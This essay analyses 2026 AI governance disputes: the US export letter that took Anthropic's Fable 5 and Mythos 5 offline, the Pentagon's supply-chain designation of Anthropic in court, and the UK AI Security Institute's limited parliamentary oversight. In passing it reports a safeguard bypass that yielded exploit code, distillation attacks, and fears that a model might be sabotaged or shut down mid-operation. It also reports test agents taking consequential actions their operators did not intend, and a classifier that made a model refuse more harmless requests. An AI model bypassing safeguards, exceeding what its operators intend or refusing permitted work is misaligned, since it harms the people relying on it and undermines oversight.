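Another obstacle, which has had less attention, is that section 4817 forbids controls on anything described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as books and films from the president's emergency economic powers. Harvard Law Review treats this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack, but it does apply to section 4817, the part of ECRA that Lutnick chose. No court has decided whether an AI model, or the text it produces, qualifies as informational material.

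### Whether using a model exports it

Even a valid export control applies only to exports, such as sending a model's weights abroad. Giving the weights to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably count too, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's home country. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back.

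BIS had long held that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in late June 2026. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely making access to technology possible does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Members probably would not have needed the bill if BIS already had that power.

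The best argument for Commerce is that some of the models' answers may themselves be controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, so instructions for building controlled hacking software might qualify, and the user certainly receives those. Because nobody can predict which dangerous answers will get past the safeguards, officials could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution. Rozenshtein, who set out this theory, thought it depended on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which was the point in dispute.

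Commerce might also point to distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review counters that, under the existing rules, giving a foreign national a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

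The argument about answers is stronger than the one about distillation, but it supports controlling certain answers, while Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. The letter also named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone make. As applied to ordinary remote users, the letter probably went beyond Commerce's existing rules, but Commerce might still have won in court. Because of the ECRA exemption, a challenger would have had to show that officials plainly exceeded their powers, and a judge might have found the question too close to conclude that they had.

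### What Congress asked and heard

Members of Congress learned of the letter when the public did. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, told CyberScoop the following Tuesday that he had not yet been briefed on the reasoning. The same article, *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, reports that Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, supported treating advanced cyber capabilities as a security matter but worried about the effect on American defenders.

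On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They had worked out Commerce's legal basis from "publicly available accounts" and expert advice. They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade officials to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process in section 4817, though they cited the wrong paragraph.

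The four wanted a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. It isn't clear whether Lutnick answered. He allowed the partial return of Mythos 5 on the day of the deadline. The two may be connected, though his letter to Anthropic credited the company's cooperation.

Congress got some answers in public on July 14, two weeks after the controls had ended. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the under secretary in charge of BIS, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to support $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. He did not mention Anthropic in the statement, but committee members raised the subject, and S&P Global (2026) reported the exchange.

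Kessler said at the hearing that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. That fits section 744.22, which lets BIS inform a company on its own, but fits poorly with section 4817, which covers only technology that several departments have helped to identify. Nobody at the hearing appears to have made Kessler choose between the two grounds.

He also denied that a phone call had prompted the letter, though he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI had stopped publishing reports, so members could not easily check the work Kessler was relying on.

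Members of both parties objected. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He had to explain himself to a committee with a say over his budget, but this accountability was limited because it came after the decision had stopped mattering to Anthropic's customers.

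Because Commerce relied on section 4817, it must also report its actions under that section to eight congressional committees at least every 180 days. Depending on when Commerce last reported, the committees might not receive a report covering the letter until December, more than five months after the controls ended.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

The only lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a litigation software startup that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On June 23 it sued in the federal court in Washington, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA and the emergency-powers law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

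Anthropic had obvious reasons to leave a court challenge to somebody else. It was talking every day to government officials who could end the controls faster than a judge could, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk.

Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* after access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". No judge ruled on that question, so Commerce can send another letter on the same legal theory. The government normally has 60 days to respond to a complaint, more than three times as long as the controls lasted, so a short restriction can easily end before a court rules on whether it was legal.

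### What ended the controls

On June 26 Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation, citing "significant progress" in the talks and the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Four days later he based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them.

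Anthropic's account matches this. The company trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It promised government testers wider early access to its strongest models, help from its staff, and computing power for their research. It also promised to share its threat-intelligence reports with the government before publishing them. Bargaining had worked once before. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had considered export controls because a South Korean telecoms company was using Mythos, and held off when Anthropic cut that company's access.

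Negotiation is therefore the only check that demonstrably changed the result. It is less certain how much it improved safety. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code that had alarmed Amazon. If that is correct, the new classifier closed a minor gap and made Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That would suggest the original order had a weak basis, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and the company had good reason to present it favourably.

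The other checks may have added pressure, but no public evidence shows that they changed what Lutnick did. Talks had reportedly begun by June 16, before the House letter and the lawsuit. European officials were also complaining about their dependence on Washington. Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reason to settle, since a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The dates don't show how much each of these influences mattered.

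Bloomberg's publication of the letter let lawmakers and lawyers examine its legal grounds. Most is-informed letters never receive such scrutiny. This one did because a popular product went offline overnight and its maker immediately explained why, so the public didn't need a confidential source to learn that something had happened. A letter that stopped only a few hundred foreign users might have attracted no attention, so the Anthropic case is poor evidence that other letters get the same exposure.

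Company influence also worked in the other direction, since Amazon's warning started the process. Amazon may simply have been acting responsibly, as a partner that finds a flaw should report it. But officials acted within days on one company's claim about another's product, before outside specialists had a chance to examine the claim.

### The case for speed and the missing standard

Officials had good reasons not to wait for an ordinary rule. Fable 5 was already on sale, and if the bypass was serious, a 30-day comment period would have given attackers another month to use it. Describing the technique in public would also have taught people how to use it. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems. McGuire called the administration's approach ad hoc and chaotic but credited it with recognising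 that such powerful models needed regulation.

A letter is also quick to undo. Commerce restored access to Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but had not formally repealed its diffusion rule more than a year after officials stopped enforcing it.

Many specialists doubted that there was an emergency. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless because similar capabilities were available elsewhere and defenders had lost a useful tool. Krikorian cited a simulated cyber attack run by Britain's AISI, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and an earlier version of Mythos in three. Officials reading a worrying report on a Friday could reasonably have given such comparisons less weight than outsiders did later.

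The need for speed excuses the lack of a hearing before the letter, but not the lack of reasons afterwards. Section 744.22 itself lets BIS give notice in the Federal Register, so officials could have published the restriction and the general reason for it while withholding the technique. They could have invited comments after the restriction took effect, as the DPA requires for urgent temporary rules. Mayer Brown also suggested using 0Y521, a temporary export-control category that would let BIS publish the technical features that worried it and apply the same criteria to every developer.

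The government needed a standard for lifting the controls as much as for imposing them. On June 12 an official tied the end of the ban to the safety of government systems, but two weeks later Lutnick tied partial access to Anthropic's safeguards and promises. A developer reading both could not tell what it would have to do to get a model back online. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for Congress, relays criticism that the process behind the reversal was opaque.

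Anthropic has started drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for scoring bypasses. It would consider how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, since asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. The standard could help officials explain why one bypass justifies a recall and another doesn't. But Amazon reported the bypass and Anthropic had two models taken offline because of it, so a government that adopted their standard should at least ask other people for comments.

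### A civilian department with a security power

No intelligence agency sent this letter. It came from the civilian department that had put its 2024 reporting plan out for public comment.

| Question | Reporting plan, 2024 | Letter to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what law? | BIS, under the DPA | The commerce secretary, under ECRA and a regulation that may not fit |
| What does the body publish? | A full draft with the threshold | An announcement that the controls had ended; no criteria |
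| Who may comment beforehand? | Anyone, for 30 days | Nobody formally; Amazon and Anthropic spoke to officials |
| What do legislators learn, and when? | The whole plan, while it was still a draft | The shutdown from Anthropic and the press; testimony a month later |
| Who can review the decision? | Courts, once the rule was final | Courts, on narrow grounds and only if a case lasts long enough |
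| What can force a change? | Comments, a court, Congress or a new president | A court or Congress; in practice, a deal with the company |

As with the diffusion rule, the choice of statute explains the difference. Anyone who simply contrasts civilian regulators with security agencies would miss this. Commerce's letter was also much harsher than the label that Order 14409 lets the NSA director apply.

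The letter may have been easier to disclose and challenge because it came from Commerce, a civilian department. Nothing suggests that the letter was classified, and Anthropic could describe it to customers within hours. Legion could then sue over it without first proving that it existed. A classified order from an intelligence agency would have made both the disclosure and the lawsuit much harder.

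The two bodies' powers also reinforce each other. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

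## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in court

The suit over the June export letter ended without a ruling, but two courts have reached different conclusions in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. By the end of September, a judge in San Francisco had struck down one designation and an appeals court in Washington had upheld the other.

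### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

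Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that no supplier could hold a veto over the department. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

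### What the statutes require

Congress wrote the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared tampering with military computer systems. The statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert those systems. He must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. The department's regulations further require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

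The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, and does not mention an adversary. Officials must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but they can postpone both when national security is urgently at stake, and Hegseth did.

Challenges under the two statutes also go to different courts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. Under the 2018 act, a company notified of its exclusion can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). In Lin's district court, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's use of the older statute, relying on the APA and the Constitution.

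The label legally excludes a company from certain defence work, but it also worried customers with no connection to defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it at least half its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. These are the company's own figures, but the government offered no evidence against them.

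### The injunction and the August judgment

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. It told Lin that officials had punished it for protected speech, denied it a hearing and gone beyond the statute. The government answered that the dispute was about contract terms and that judges should be "most deferential" to the department's predictions about supply-chain risk.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. She wrote that the record "strongly suggests" that the government's reasons were a pretext for retaliation (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). If officials were worried about the chain of command, they "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The order (Lin, 2026) left the department free to do that or to change suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and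 both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then she had the department's records, in which the whole case for the designation was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time and was not the official the regulations put in charge of the risk assessment.

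The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government dropped that claim. Its lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. But the department tests each version before using it, and the lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining justification was a lack of trust, which the memo attributed partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

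Lin found that this was retaliation for speech, that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply, and that the designation was arbitrary and violated the statute. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but held that even the greatest deference could not justify a designation with no evidence of a plan for covert sabotage. It also counted against Michael that he emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Insurance Journal reported that the NSA and other agencies also kept working with the company.

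Hegseth had sent congressional committees six identical notices that did not discuss less intrusive measures. The government called the omission a harmless error. Lin disagreed, because nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against several agencies.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, accepted that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a real problem for a commander and a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows.

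### The opposite result in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act but agreeing to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a war. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported that the department reconsidered the designation in June and kept it.

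On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the officials considered authorised (quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). He also raised the prospect of an "overly constrained" model shutting down and causing an operation to fail (Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech.

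The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement, because a company can be "any person" without being an adversary. The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and the government did not try to defend the order. But the two courts read much the same memo and reached opposite conclusions about motive. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model, while the majority in Washington asked whether the department's fear was reasonable. How much each court deferred to the department probably mattered as much as the statutes' wording.

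Several lawyers think the majority read the 2018 act too broadly. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. The objection to the broad reading is strong because Anthropic had told the department exactly which uses it would not accept, whereas a saboteur hides what a product will do.

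The ruling is also in tension with the same court's August ruling on Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that had challenged its place on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that officials must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before they apply the label, unless there is a particular need for urgency. Hesai won on that procedural point but stayed on the list while the department reconsidered.

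### Where the litigation stands

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive, which is a small sample.

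For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, but Lin's judgment blocks the wider measures, including Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Any appeal goes to the Ninth Circuit, so the Supreme Court may eventually have to choose between the two approaches.

| Question | The designation of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what law? | The defence secretary, under two procurement statutes |
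| What does the body publish? | A social media post; the memo behind it only after Anthropic sued |
| Who may comment beforehand? | Nobody; Anthropic negotiated over the contract but never saw the grounds for the label |
| What do legislators learn, and when? | Committees received notices at the time of the designation, without the required discussion of alternatives |
| Who can review the decision? | A district court and an appeals court, if the company sues |
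| What can force a change? | A court order, which halted the widest measures after about five weeks; a statute; a deal with the company |

### Who can sue over a security decision

Federal courts hear cases only from parties with standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A citizen's general interest in seeing the government obey the law is not enough. Anthropic met this test easily because the designation letter named the company and it was losing customers.

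The statutes set out specific steps that Lin could check. She did not need expertise in AI to see that the wrong under secretary had written the risk assessment. Anthropic also had constitutional claims that did not depend on either statute. Section 3252 lets the department limit disclosure in some cases, but secrecy hardly hindered the court's review because the government filed its entire record on the public docket.

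People outside the industry have almost none of this when an agency sets a secret threshold. Suppose the NSA sets its threshold under Order 14409 too high, and a dangerous model goes on sale without the "covered" label. A hospital that fears a cyber attack has received no letter and does not know the threshold. It cannot show that an attack is coming or that a stricter threshold would prevent one. The order contains no statutory steps for a judge to check and creates no enforceable rights. The Constitution would not help much either, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the government generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private violence.

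Judicial review therefore mostly protects developers from overly harsh officials and does little for people whom officials have failed to protect. Even a developer could find a "covered" label harder to challenge than Anthropic's designation. Lin's due process ruling required both damage to the company's reputation and the loss of a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts. A "covered" label alone probably takes away no such right.

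Outsiders can still file briefs in a case that someone else has brought. Retired officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google did so for Anthropic in Washington. So did 149 former judges, who argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception, according to Gibson Dunn (2026). The court turned away a one-page brief from a private individual. These briefs can influence a ruling, but the people who file them depend on a company that has its own reasons to sue and may settle or withdraw at any time.

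Courts also decide only whether an action is legal. Neither court ruled on whether AI is reliable enough to control weapons or whether the government should use it for mass surveillance. Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the department could still buy a model from a company that accepts all lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit had good reason not to choose the military's AI suppliers, but that reason does less to justify leniency toward officials who skip steps Congress required by law. The larger policy questions belong to Congress, whose committees received Hegseth's incomplete notices in March and, as Lin noted, did not ask for more information.

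## The UK AI Security Institute and Parliament

American judges could check the Pentagon's label for Anthropic against statutes that set out steps for officials to follow. Judges have almost nothing similar to check for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which can test frontier models but not ban them. Members of Parliament have still asked about AISI repeatedly, so its record helps show how much control legislators gain by paying attention to an agency.

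### A research unit without a statute

Ministers set up AISI in the science department in November 2023, without an act of Parliament. It therefore has no legal duties of its own and no formal independence from the minister, who could close it without a vote. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, which has worked fairly well so far. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but they think its early access has been under threat.

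It is unclear which department AISI now belongs to. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the science department with the business department (Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026)). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both the merged department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office also announced in September that AISI had a new vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Yet on November 30 the AISI web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed the institute in the old science department.

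Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that peers asked an urgent question about the end of that department, but by then Burnham had already decided. A British prime minister can reorganise departments without asking Parliament first. Moving AISI is even easier because it has no statutory functions to transfer.

### What Parliament heard about the new name

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The Commons had risen for a recess the day before. When it returned on February 24, Kyle's department made a written statement to the House, and Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Foreign officials and defence experts thus heard the news ten days before members did. Kyle deserves credit for informing Parliament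 on its first day back, but he could have done it before the recess.

In his letter, Kyle reported decisions and did not ask for a view on them. AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of the department. Kyle had already told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and had started a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. He wrote that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body, but cited no survey or consultation.

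Ministers have not quite agreed on how much changed. The written statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), described the priorities as ones the team had "always focused on". A year later, Narayan said that AISI had "increasingly concentrated" on national security and that the name probably helped with recruitment too. He admitted that he had this second-hand, since the decision came before his time. The statement implies that Kyle changed only the institute's name, whereas Narayan's account implies that he also changed a public body's mission without asking Parliament. The letter suggests something in between. It dropped some subjects and added a team, but it also included a warning that future risks might come from the models themselves, an old concern of AI safety researchers.

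AISI's security partners are easier to identify. According to Kyle, the defence ministry's science laboratory works with AISI to assess whether models could help with science that has both civilian and military uses. He also named the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. Khlaaf took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. The letter gives that reading only limited support, because it describes the laboratory assessing what models can do, not deploying them. Under Order 14409 the NSA director makes the designation, whereas in Britain the intelligence agency advises and the civilian institute runs the tests.

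### Who can question AISI

Any member of either House can put a written question to ministers, who have to reply but can avoid answering it. In July 2025 a member asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the department that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, but didn't say whether AISI would get the powers. In March 2026 another member asked how AISI receives systematic reports of AI incidents in critical infrastructure. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote about close collaboration with developers and up to £27 million for research, but named no reporting system, which suggests that one may not have existed.

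Each department also has a Commons select committee, which examines its spending, administration and policy. Committees can summon people and papers, though by convention ministers decide which officials appear and what they may disclose. Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee questioned Narayan in public on July 8, 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The same month it asked to meet AISI, and nobody confirmed the request for weeks. AISI replied in September, offering a date in the party-conference recess, when members would be away. On September 7, Byrne told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). He wanted a new date in a sitting week and an answer by September 15.

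De Zoete gave evidence in public on October 13, about three months after the first request. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists him alongside the Cabinet Office's most senior official and a director general from the merged department. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta appeared an hour earlier, so members could ask both the institute and the companies whose models it tests how the arrangement works.

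The delay may have been due more to confusion than to evasion. Between the request and the letter, the country changed prime minister and AISI's department ceased to exist. AISI was also dealing with its own accident. On the day of Byrne's letter, Narayan told both Houses in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access. It stopped the work, investigated, published its findings and began to tighten its controls. AISI's record of disclosure is better than that of CAISI, which had stopped publishing altogether by then. But AISI investigated itself, whereas in Britain a branch separate from the aviation regulator investigates plane crashes.

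The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, checks the accounts of the department that funds AISI. It can also report on whether a body gives value for money, but the law forbids it to question the merits of a policy. It could therefore examine whether AISI's tests find enough flaws to justify their cost, but not whether Britain should license frontier models instead of testing them by agreement.

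Members of the public can request information from AISI under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 because it is part of a government department. If officials refuse, the applicant can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. The act has exemptions for commercial secrets and national security, but officials generally have to weigh these against the public interest in disclosure. They need not do so for information that came from GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, or that relates to it. So the more closely AISI works with the NCSC, the more of its files can be withheld regardless of the public interest. In this small way, routine cooperation with a security agency can reduce openness without a vote or a decision to keep any particular document secret.

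A statute would not automatically have made AISI more open. Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a civilian funder of ambitious science, by an act in 2022 but left it outside the Freedom of Information Act.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Select committees have no general right to see classified material. Parliament relies on the Intelligence and Security Committee to examine such material. The committee took its present form under the Justice and Security Act 2013, and its nine members come from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then votes on its own members. The committee chooses its chair. It oversees the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and works mostly in private.

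The act generally lets the committee examine an operation only if the operation is over and is of significant national interest. It also lets a secretary of state withhold some sensitive information from the committee. The prime minister sees the committee's reports before Parliament does and can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. The prime minister can also affect when reports are published. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020, after a general election and a long delay in appointing new members. The committee still has some independence from the government. In July 2020 its members elected a chair whom Downing Street had not wanted.

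A memorandum agreed with the prime minister extends the committee's remit beyond the three agencies to certain security and intelligence units in the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office. When the 2013 act was going through Parliament, ministers indicated that the committee would oversee practically all of central government's intelligence and security work. Since then, governments have given other departments security tasks such as screening foreign investment, protecting telecoms networks and tracking disinformation. In its annual report for 2021–22, the committee complained that ministers had refused to update the memorandum to reflect these changes. Ministers usually answered that the departments' own select committees could oversee the work.

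In May 2025 the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, publicly objected that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, part of which the committee oversees. He also said the committee had too little money to keep up with the growth of the agencies.

AISI is not on the memorandum's list, and most of its security work appears to fall outside the committee's remit. The committee can ask GCHQ about the NCSC's work with AISI, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, but it can't examine AISI's own files on the same project. In the Ministry of Defence, the memorandum covers Defence Intelligence, which does not include the defence laboratory. Even a formal move to the Cabinet Office would not automatically bring AISI within the remit, because the memorandum covers only named units there.

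As a result, Byrne's committee can summon AISI's director but has no right to the classified part of his work, while the committee cleared for secrets has no clear right to summon him. Neal argued that British politicians now treat security as ordinary business, and that seems right for AISI's public work. The ministers' answer about select committees is weak for the classified part, and outsiders cannot tell how large that part is. Extending the memorandum would fix this gap in oversight without a new act.

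### The argument over powers

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports of a planned bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government had not introduced the bill by the time of Clark's evasive answer in July 2025.

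The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, pressed Narayan harder on February 25, 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, uncorrected transcript, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. Narayan pointed to the legal conditions on automated decision-making, and accepted that most other regulators check compliance afterwards. Onwurah, attending as a guest, asked whether the government had finished its review of gaps in AI regulation, and Narayan said he had not seen a single review covering all of AI. When she asked whether AISI would get a statutory footing, he replied that its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to reform its design, though he would keep the matter under review.

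His argument has some merit, because a company may show more to a tester it trusts than to an inspector it fears, and AISI got its early access without threats. Most leading developers are also in the United States or China, where a British order would be hard to enforce. But even with access, if AISI finds something alarming and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do about it.

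Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a Lords debate on June 16, four days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline because of the American export letter. One peer said that AISI had found ways round both models' safeguards before launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but did not confirm what it had found. She described the advice that officials had given to companies and regulators, and repeated the case for regulating AI sector by sector.

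If the peer was right, the British government knew of a weakness before release but could only give advice. The US government did act, but another peer complained that it had gone from "no AI regulation at all to 100% control". Neither country had a published standard for deciding whether the models should go on sale.

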